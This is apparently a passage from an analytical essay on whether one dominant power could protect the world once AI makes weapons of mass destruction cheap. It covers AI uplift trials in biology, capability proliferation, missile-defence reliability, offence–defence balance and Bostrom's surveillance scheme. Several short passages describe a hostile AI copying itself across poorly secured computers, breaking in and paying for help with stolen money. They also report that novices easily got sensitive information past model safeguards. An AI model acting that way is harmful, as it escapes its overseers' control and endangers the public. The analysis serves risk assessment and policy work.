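Losing the filter raises the risk by more than the greater numbers alone would. Suppose 800,000 people in the world have the skill to use some weapon. In the general population one person in a million would use it, but among the skilled only one in ten million would. The expected number of people with both skill and motive is then 0.08, so most likely there is nobody. Now suppose AI gives the skill to 80 million people who resemble the population as a whole. The expected number rises to 80, a thousand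 times higher, although only a hundred times as many people have the skill.

But the 80 million might not resemble the whole population. Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that bad actors may not use an ability just because they have it. Following an AI model's instructions for months takes more patience than most disturbed people have. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He still considers these obstacles flimsy protection, because some terrorists plan for years, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and the motive has to arise only once.

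Attackers still need patience, the part of the old filter that AI has not yet removed. If that need deterred nine in ten would-be attackers, the 80 people in the example would fall to eight, which is still a hundred times the original figure. The need for patience might also weaken as AI systems do more of the work themselves.

### What AI adds on paper and at the bench

AI models now contain a great deal of biological knowledge, and novices can use it, at least for work on a computer. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity.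 Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with novices, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

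The result was quite different in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance and had to choose their own procedures and materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

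The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. But so few people succeeded that the trial gave little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

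They therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, after the results were in. It estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed in a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though the analysis gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the staff tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Participants who used the models more did no better at that task than those who used them less. The AI and internet groups both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

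In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They were also paid, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, which somewhat supports the point about patience. But they had only mid-2025 models and four hours of training in how to use them.

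The age of the models mattered. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one of the central tasks, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of them used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing the correct materials, which made clumsiness at the bench seem to be the main reason that only 12 finished.

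Many failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill therefore came from a lack of knowledge, and the models had often supplied the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been more capable. Better advice might roughly double the success rate on a task of this kind, but most novices would still fail.

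Success in a laboratory also does not translate directly into attacks. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. One would expect the risk to rise less than the success rate if lack of materials and lack of motive also hold attackers back. These estimates deserve some caution, because the same kind of forecaster had overestimated how many participants would succeed in the original trial.

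AI companies have run their own tests. Último Segundo describes a small 2024 experiment in which Anthropic found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance on basic biology procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then placed the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

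Anthropic took this step because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to attempt such a weapon. This does not show that the model would help them, and a written plan leaves out the lab work at which most of Hong's participants failed. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong's interval for laboratory tasks includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two sets of tests measured different things.

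Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek news site Enikos, reporting on a *New York Times* analysis. According to the analysis, newer models trained directly on genetic data are the greater danger. Enikos also writes that some of the suspicious requests to Anthropic's models seem to have come from state laboratories. Those users would already have had skills and equipment, so the trials with novices don't measure how much AI helps them.

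The evidence is consistent with AI having greatly lowered the knowledge barrier and somewhat lowered the skill barrier. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, this means each weak actor now has a better chance at several of the steps. Small improvements at each step multiply, so if AI raised a novice's chance at each of five steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 3 to 17 per cent.

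### How an ability spreads once one model has it

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training the first model that can guide a novice through some dangerous task. If the cost of matching that model halves every year, as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, it falls to about $31 million after five years and about $1 million after ten. The figures are invented, but *AI and Cheap Weapons* depends on a decline of this kind, which it calls "Proliferation by Default". At first only the richest companies can afford the ability, then many companies and most governments, and eventually small organisations.

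The first company will meanwhile have moved on to better models. But if the capability lag stays constant at, say, a year, everyone else gains each ability a year after the leader does. A lead therefore gives people time to prepare for a danger that requires a fixed level of ability, such as making a known pathogen, but doesn't protect them from it for long.

Anyone who steals or buys the model, or downloads an open-weight one, pays only the cost of running it. Developers cannot easily leave out the dangerous skills, because medical researchers and chemical companies often need a model to have the same skills that a weapon-maker needs. Allison and Herzog argue similarly that although there is no commercial market for a model that designs nuclear bombs, companies compete to build general models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability carries over to nuclear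 engineering.

The cost of training may offer even less protection in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively small model, trained on detailed genetic data, can design new viruses. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said they had used such models to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses. These were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers were experts with a laboratory in which to build and test the designs.

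All of this concerns the spread of software. A group that downloads a capable model gains knowledge, and perhaps better guidance in laboratory work, but it doesn't gain materials such as uranium or the patience to build a weapon. Computer attacks require little besides software, so the ability to carry them out should spread about as fast as the models do. The ability to make biological weapons will spread more slowly, at a rate that depends partly on how well governments control materials.

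### Could AI help a state hide a bomb?

The claim that AI will spread the ability to cause mass destruction is hardest to support for nuclear weapons, because AI advice doesn't remove the need to enrich uranium. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could still make a secret programme easier to run and harder to find. They built a simple simulation in which states try to hide such programmes from inspectors.

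The simulation starts the hiders with a score of 20 and the inspectors with 50, because inspectors are thought to have the lead today. The hiders' score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits that software cannot remove. The inspectors' score rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. The gap between the scores sets the chance of detection, which never falls below 10 per cent.

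Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or one attempt every twenty years between them. They then vary how quickly the hiders' tools improve and whether governments invest early and heavily in detection. In a second version, states become up to four times as likely to try once the hiders have a large lead. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), which gives the following results:

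| Initial doubling time of the hiders' tools | Ordinary detection | Heavy early investment in detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Heavy investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection removes nearly all of the risk when progress is slow, but makes little difference when progress is very fast, because the hiders still overtake the inspectors within a few years. The highest figure, 76 per cent, also depends on states trying more often. If they kept to one attempt every twenty years, the risk could not exceed about 36 per cent, even if inspectors caught only the minimum of one programme in ten.

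Allison and Herzog describe the simulation as a way of organising the problem, not a prediction. Its most doubtful assumption is that the ability to build and hide a bomb will improve as fast as AI does. The seven-month doubling time comes from progress in AI models, and nobody has measured anything like it in a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who suggests states may struggle to absorb the new tools, since complexity and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it.

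Even the worst result in the table would mean a few more nuclear states, not thousands of individuals with bombs. That would increase the danger from a few powerful actors, which Bostrom calls Type-2a, but it would not bring the easy-bomb world any closer.

### Killing millions and ending civilisation

Amodei thinks a biological attack could kill millions of people or more. Even several million deaths would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. An engineered pandemic might conceivably reach that threshold, but the laboratory trials tested only whether novices could perform standard procedures. Making a pathogen far worse than any in nature would require the kind of expert judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes years to acquire. There is fair evidence that mass casualties are becoming easier to cause, but this is not enough to support the first premise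 of the unilateral defence argument, which concerns technology that can devastate a civilisation.

Mirror life is the candidate that scientists have discussed most seriously. Many of the molecules in living things, including DNA and proteins, can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. In the worst case, it would spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

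Nobody has made a mirror organism, and making one that could reproduce would be very difficult. According to a report that accompanied a 2024 warning in *Science*, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "the next one to few decades". Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether people can create mirror life and what it would do. One general reason to doubt the worst case is that an organism that others cannot digest may itself find little it can eat. Amodei suggests that AI could make mirror life possible sooner, but only with models far more capable than today's.

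Mirror life would be useless to almost anyone with ordinary aims, because it would kill its makers too. *AI and Cheap Weapons* lists possible exceptions, such as a government that wanted an ultimate deterrent or a cult that wanted the world to end. If the worst case is correct, the number of people able to make mirror life would matter less than whether anyone did, since one careless laboratory would be enough to cause the catastrophe. In their warning in *Science*, Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

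## Can one defender stop attacks once many people have the means?

If a destructive technology has already spread to many people and nobody can take it back, a protector that relies on interception must stop each attack after somebody has decided to carry it out. The difficulty depends on the threat, because one provider can protect the whole world against some threats, but protection against others fails unless everyone takes part.

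### Best shots and weakest links

Economists call national defence a public good because one citizen's protection leaves no less for the others, and the government can't exclude anyone in the country from it. In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's contributions combine. The largest single contribution determines how much everyone gets of a "best-shot" good, while the smallest determines how much everyone gets of a "weakest-link" good. For many other goods, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, the contributions add up.

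The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) classes asteroid defence as a best-shot good, because one successful interception protects everyone. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written for Resources, the economist Scott Barrett imagines learning that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because doing so would be worthwhile even for a single country acting alone.

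Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government that could help contain the disease. That government fell in 1991, and around 2008 Barrett thought there was a good chance that eradication would no longer be possible.

When several countries could provide a best-shot good, it may still go unsupplied. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* notes that each country's leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay. Hirshleifer found in experiments that such free-riding could be worse for best-shot goods than for others, though people contributed more to every kind than simple theory predicted. If only one protector is strong enough to act, it cannot leave the job to anyone else. This gives some support to premise 4 of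 the unilateral defence argument, that the protector will protect everyone, but only when the protector cannot save itself without saving the rest.

An asteroid is also an unusually simple threat, because it comes alone and, unlike a human attacker, cannot look for gaps in the defence. A protector facing many human attackers may not need help from other countries, but it has to stop every attack if a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

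### Which threats can one defender handle?

Long-range missiles are the closest to the asteroid case. A country with good enough interceptors in the right places could shoot down a missile headed for another country's city without that city's help. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that the last phase of an intercontinental missile's flight takes less than a minute, so interceptors for that phase must be very close to the area they defend. Interceptors meant to hit the missile while its engines are still burning must be near the launch site or in orbit. A single protector would therefore need bases across much of the world.

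Drone swarms require a more local defence. Small drones with short-range weapons can threaten any building, so the defender needs guns or drones of its own near each likely target. One power could pay for all of this equipment, but attackers who did not care which city they hit would choose one it had left unprotected.

One laboratory can design a vaccine for the world, so inventing a vaccine is a best-shot task. Containing a pandemic is a weakest-link task because an outbreak that continues in one country can spread to others. The protector must therefore find cases and deliver doses even in countries where it may have no authority. Similarly, one company can write a repair for a software flaw, but each hospital or power station has to install it. The total damage from a cyberattack is usually the sum of the harm to those that haven't installed the repair. But if many of them depend on one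 supplier or network, a single break-in there affects them all, which resembles a weakest-link failure.

A hostile AI system could belong to either type, depending on whether it can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a robot weapon out of human control needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before it stops. A software agent needs none of these and can replicate. If it runs in one data centre, whoever shuts down that centre protects everyone, but once it has spread across thousands of poorly secured computers around the world, the defender has to find every copy.

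### How reliable the defence must be

If the defender stops each attack with probability q, and the results are independent, the chance of stopping all n attacks is q^n. Even a very good defence is unlikely to survive a large number of attacks without a failure:

| Chance of stopping each attack | Chance of stopping all 10 | All 100 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
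| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 attacks, a defender can miss only about one attack in 9,500 on average. If 8,000 members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual each tried once, the defender could miss only about one in 76,000 to have the same chance of stopping them all.

These figures apply when a single failure is a catastrophe. If a weapon kills a million people per use, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would raise the number of attempts needed to devastate civilisation from about 1,200 to about 120,000, though the death toll could still be terrible. Against 1,000 attempts to release a pathogen that could devastate civilisation with one release, the same defence would fail about ten times. Interception is therefore much more promising against weapons that must be used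 many times to devastate civilisation than against anything that spreads by itself.

The assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently also matters. If all the defender's sensors have the same blind spot, the attacks that exploit it will succeed together. Failures are then rarer but larger, as they are when attackers act in groups. Attackers can also learn from each other's successes, so the defender may have to close a gap very quickly after the first attack gets through.

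### Detection, speed, coverage and attribution

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, applies the same formula to missile warheads and shows why detection can matter more than firepower. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires four at every warhead. If the shots are independent, each warhead is hit with 99.84 per cent probability, and the chance of stopping 100 warheads is about 85 per cent. Now suppose each warhead also has a 1 per cent chance of going unrecognised by the sensors, in which case no interceptor is fired at it. The chance of stopping all 100 falls to 31 per cent, and even with unlimited interceptors it could not exceed 37 per cent. Wilkening calls this a common-mode failure, because it affects every shot at the target.

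Decoys make detection harder and force the defender to choose between missing warheads and running out of interceptors. Suppose an attacker sends 10 warheads and 100 decoys. On a cautious setting, the sensors might recognise 90 per cent of the warheads and mistake 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads. The defender would then have 19 targets to shoot at and would, on average, ignore one real warhead. On a more sensitive setting, the sensors might recognise 99 per cent of the warheads but mistake half of the decoys for warheads, which gives about 60 targets.

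In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's missiles were so badly designed that they swerved in flight and shed fragments that acted as accidental decoys. This confused the American Patriot system. Wilkening reports that a Patriot interceptor apparently had a 9 to 25 per cent chance of destroying its target, or possibly less, much lower than the original estimates.

A defender watching for engineered diseases or hostile software would also face false alarms. If one event in a million is an attack, and the monitoring system wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. The defender may not have time to investigate them all. An intercontinental missile from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes, and its engines would burn for only the first three to five. An infection usually gives the defender more time, but people can carry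 it to other countries before anyone recognises it. Software can attack in less time than a person needs to read the warning, so the defender may have to automate its response.

Attackers can also avoid the defence. The American Physical Society lists short-range missiles launched from ships near the coast, cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones as ways to get round a shield against intercontinental missiles. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* mentions putting the bomb in a shipping container. A protector would have to cover all these routes, and its radars and satellites are also targets.

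A defender can sometimes stop an attack without knowing who is responsible, but may need to know to prevent the next one, because an attacker who fails without being caught can try again. Satellites can see where a missile comes from, whereas a pathogen or a piece of software may be hard to trace. If 1,000 attackers each try ten times, the defender faces 10,000 attacks. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, its chance of missing each one must be no more than about one in 95,000.

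### The record of missile defence

Missile defence is the longest and most expensive attempt at interception. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, puts American spending on it at more than $500 billion over 70 years, mostly on systems to stop nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society found in 2025 that no system developed so far had been shown to work against a realistic threat of that kind. It expected the capabilities of American systems to stay low for another 15 years, even though it considered only a North Korean launch of one missile or of ten in quick succession. Russia and China have larger and more advanced forces.

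In May 2025 President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a much more ambitious shield that he said would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, according to Science News's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects the comparison between this shield and Israel's Iron Dome, which reportedly disables 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it is meant to stop. If a shield stopped each warhead with 90 per cent probability, the formula gives a 35 per cent chance that it would stop all ten warheads in an attack. A country can endure an occasional conventional rocket, but one nuclear warhead on a large city could kill a million people.

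The opponent in these studies is a state with its own missile engineers, and a terrorist group would be much weaker. Wilkening also thought the United States, with more money and better technology, might stay ahead of countermeasures from countries like North Korea, though probably not from Russia or China. A protector with an even greater lead might do better. The missile record shows that enormous spending and a large technical advantage can fall well short of the required reliability, but it doesn't prove that interception is impossible.

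A partly built shield can also increase the number of weapons that the finished one would have to stop. The American Physical Society observes that defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects rivals immediately. Russia and China have a reason to build more missiles, and new kinds of missile, in case the defence improves.

### How investment changes the balance

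The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. It can change as both sides spend more, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. A wall along half of a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the defender's budget may therefore far more than double its protection, even if the invader's army also doubles.

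They apply the idea to software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, known as zero-days. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If both search at random, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. It falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero once both sides have found everything. Better search tools, including AI, would help both sides find more flaws, which would harm security at first and improve it later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

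Proliferation makes the last few flaws more dangerous. Suppose a protector has found and repaired 90 of 100 flaws. An attacker who finds ten of the original 100 at random will have about one that still works. But 20 such attackers, searching independently, will together find nearly nine of the ten that remain. As the number of attackers grows, the protector can rely less on its remaining flaws staying hidden and has to find practically all of them. It must also find them faster than programmers introduce new ones, a problem that the simple formula leaves out.

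Defence wins at high levels of investment only if it can cover every route, a condition Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation. They doubt that missile defence can meet it. In a model of missiles fired at a ship, they assume the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the attacking missiles. If it fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, so the ship is worse off when both arsenals grow in proportion. The defender could in principle fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way.

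Drones might be different, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, though far from certain, that large enough defensive swarms could saturate the airspace around a target.

The paper leaves pathogens to future research. Stopping every attack looks difficult if the defender needs a separate vaccine for each pathogen, because nobody knows how many dangerous pathogens are possible. Measures that block many diseases at once would have a better chance.

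### Does defence cost more than attack?

The essay on offence-dominant weapons makes the stronger claim, in a footnote, that as threats and attackers multiply, spending on defence must grow exponentially while spending on offence grows only linearly, because attackers can concentrate on whatever the defender has neglected. For example, releasing two pandemics at once costs far less than preparing for several at once. An attacker might also make hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of interceptors obsolete by building faster missiles or more of them.

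The essay gives no derivation of the exponential growth, and a simple case does not produce it. Take interceptors that each have an independent 80 per cent chance of hitting. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping ten missiles, the defender needs three interceptors for each, or 30 in all. For 1,000 missiles it needs six for each, or 6,000. The attack has grown by a factor of 100 and the defence by a factor of 200. That is worse than proportional growth but far from exponential. (In practice, common-mode failures would prevent the defender from reaching that reliability just by buying interceptors.)

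The argument about gaps is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on exponential growth. Suppose there are 50 gaps in the defence, each of which costs the defender $1 billion to close and the attacker $10 million to use. Closing 49 of them costs $49 billion, and the attacker can still use the last one for $10 million. A rich protector might afford all $50 billion, but money doesn't help if nobody knows how to close one of the gaps.

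*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* replies that defenders will adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner could justify paying for any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers are worth. The more a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims can justify spending against it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume defenders won't adapt. But the defence still requires an effective countermeasure to exist and to be ready before the first attack, since a civilisation may not survive that attack to adapt afterwards.

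### Where defenders have the advantage

Even the essay on offence-dominant weapons accepts that defence wins in cryptography. Each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, but adds almost no work for the owner's computer. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Attackers therefore usually look for other ways in, such as stealing the key or exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software.

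The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence–defence balance rarely changes. He shows that the rate of death in war had no clear trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons developed from swords to nuclear bombs. Computing has also become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. He tentatively suggests this is because attackers must defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out, so a technology that favours attack does not give either side a clear advantage.

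*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* answers that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people fight and what they fight about. If a terrible weapon frightened everyone into keeping the peace, deaths would fall even though attacking had become easier. NDU Press (2021) also disputes that the balance is stable. It says the balance has shifted constantly throughout history, but argues that it is now moving towards defence on the battlefield.

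*You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* doubts that technologies have a built-in balance between offense and defense, since a weapon's effect depends largely on politics and strategy. It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology. That exception matters because Tabarrok's explanation works best for states and criminals, who have something to protect. A terrorist who expects to die in the attack does not have to defend anything afterwards. Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to ask for proof before accepting that a new technology has changed the balance between armies, but it is much less relevant to individuals with a weapon of mass destruction.

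A commenter on the essay about offence-dominant weapons argues that a terrorist cell may be able to harm the strongest powers but will never be able to defeat them, because drone swarms can stop other drone swarms and biological weapons act slowly. This may well be right, but a protector could survive every attack and still fail to protect a billion other people.

### "Good AI" against "bad AI"

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is often associated with the view that good AI systems will stop bad ones. The strongest argument for it is that defenders will probably have more resources. They can legally buy computers, hire staff and get help from the authorities, and they can test their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. If intelligence alone decided the outcome, the side with more and better AI would usually win.

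But the defender also has to succeed in the physical world. An AI system might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to give them to people. Better AI helps more with the best-shot part of the work, such as designing the vaccine, than with the weakest-link part, such as getting it to everyone. Dubber and Lazar accordingly treat defensive AI as only one of three measures against autonomous cyber weapons, along with keeping the weapons away from rogue actors and giving essential services backups that work without computers.

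Several imperfect layers of defence can be very effective together. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. But an attack that needs only a few steps may face just one layer. A hostile AI weaker than the defender in most respects could still cause a catastrophe if it were better at the one thing that mattered, such as designing a pathogen.

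The law may also keep the defender from acting. A hostile AI can break into computers to copy itself and pay for help with stolen money. A company that owns the defending AI is responsible for what it does, and in most cases it may not enter someone else's computer without the owner's permission. Police could have wider powers, but these often end at a national border. And a dangerous system may do nothing illegal for a long time, perhaps gathering money and influence with its owner's approval, so the defender has no legal grounds to intervene until it is too late.

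The legal limits are less fixed than the physical ones, because governments could change the law or run the defensive AI themselves, and in an emergency they might ignore the limits. A protector with permission to enter any computer in the world would be far more effective, but everyone else would have good reason to worry about what else it might do there. If it could also shut down systems that had not yet attacked anyone, it would be deciding who may have the technology, which is defence by denial rather than interception.

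## Can one power keep the means from everyone else?

If no defence against a weapon exists, a protector can keep people safe only by preventing others from getting it. If it succeeded, it would never have to stop an attack, but it would have to control what other people, companies and governments can make, including those that have done nothing wrong.

### Starting early

The main argument for starting early is that enforcement gets harder with time. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that as the cost of training AI falls, an authority that waits has to watch more people and intrude further into their lives. Suppose ten organisations can afford to train a dangerous model that costs $1 billion, and the number doubles each time the price halves. If the price halves every year, 320 organisations could afford it after five years, about 10,000 after ten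 and about ten million after twenty. An authority could post inspectors in ten organisations, but it would need something close to mass surveillance to check ten million.

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. Preventing their spread may be much easier than controlling them afterwards, when an authority has to destroy what people have built and stop them from using what they know.

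An authority could keep a dangerous technology from the public and still allow some of its benefits. The essay on offence-dominant weapons suggests that the American and Chinese governments might take over the whole AI supply chain and check every powerful system centrally. People could still use an AI medical researcher to find new drugs, but the authority would monitor it, or alter it beforehand, so that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon. The essay mentions inspections, sanctions and the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants as examples of how an authority could deal with those who tried to build the dangerous technology anyway.

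Early action is difficult because the evidence of danger is weakest at that stage. When only ten companies can train the dangerous model, nobody has yet used one to kill anyone, so the authority must restrain some of the world's richest companies based on a forecast. By the time the evidence convinces everyone, thousands of organisations may be able to train one.

For some weapons, the authority can control an ingredient instead of watching people. Bostrom calls this a great way to reduce certain threats. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant weakens the main barrier to making a nuclear bomb. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people would not own the machines. Controlling ingredients does nothing when they are already everywhere, like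 the glass, metal and batteries in his story of the easy bomb. He regards censorship as a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover what it hides.

### Watching everyone

When the ingredients are common and the knowledge has spread, the authority has to watch people. Bostrom imagines one way it might do this, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software interprets the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the pictures and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

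Bostrom calculates that if the cost of surveillance fell to around $140 per person a year, the authorities could monitor the whole world's population for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, but Bostrom thinks falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing may soon make such monitoring affordable. He also thinks that at $140 it would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

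Surveillance has a large advantage over last-minute interception because preparations take time, which gives the authority many chances to notice them. Suppose a plot takes 20 days to prepare and the system has a 50 per cent chance of spotting it each day. If the days are independent, the system will miss only about one plot in a million. But some plotters may know a place the cameras cannot see or a procedure the software does not recognise, and the system would miss them every day. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people had found such a blind spot, eight would succeed, and even one success would be catastrophic if the weapon were a pathogen able to kill billions.

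Bostrom accepts that the system's success would depend on how long the weapon takes to use, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. Telling them apart is difficult in biology, since someone growing a dangerous virus may perform the same movements as someone developing a vaccine. To be safe, the authorities might detain people on suspicion. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

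Bostrom also argues that a government would have to build the surveillance system before the danger appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. The authorities would then have hours or days to respond, but building reliable surveillance of everyone, and winning political support for it, would take many years. A government could leave most of the system switched off until it was needed, though Bostrom admits that even this might make oppression more likely.

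He cites the Cold War as evidence against the hope that a clear enough danger would lead governments to cooperate in time. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Surveillance inside one country would not be enough either. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everybody. Whoever tries to keep the means of destruction from everyone else must therefore be able to compel governments as well as individuals. Bostrom says a dominant superpower would be enough to satisfy his hypothesis if it could "unilaterally […] impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world". The hypothesis does not require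 the superpower's methods to be fully legitimate. It also leaves open whether any superpower could do this. The United States once came closer to that position than any country has since.

### Four years of nuclear monopoly

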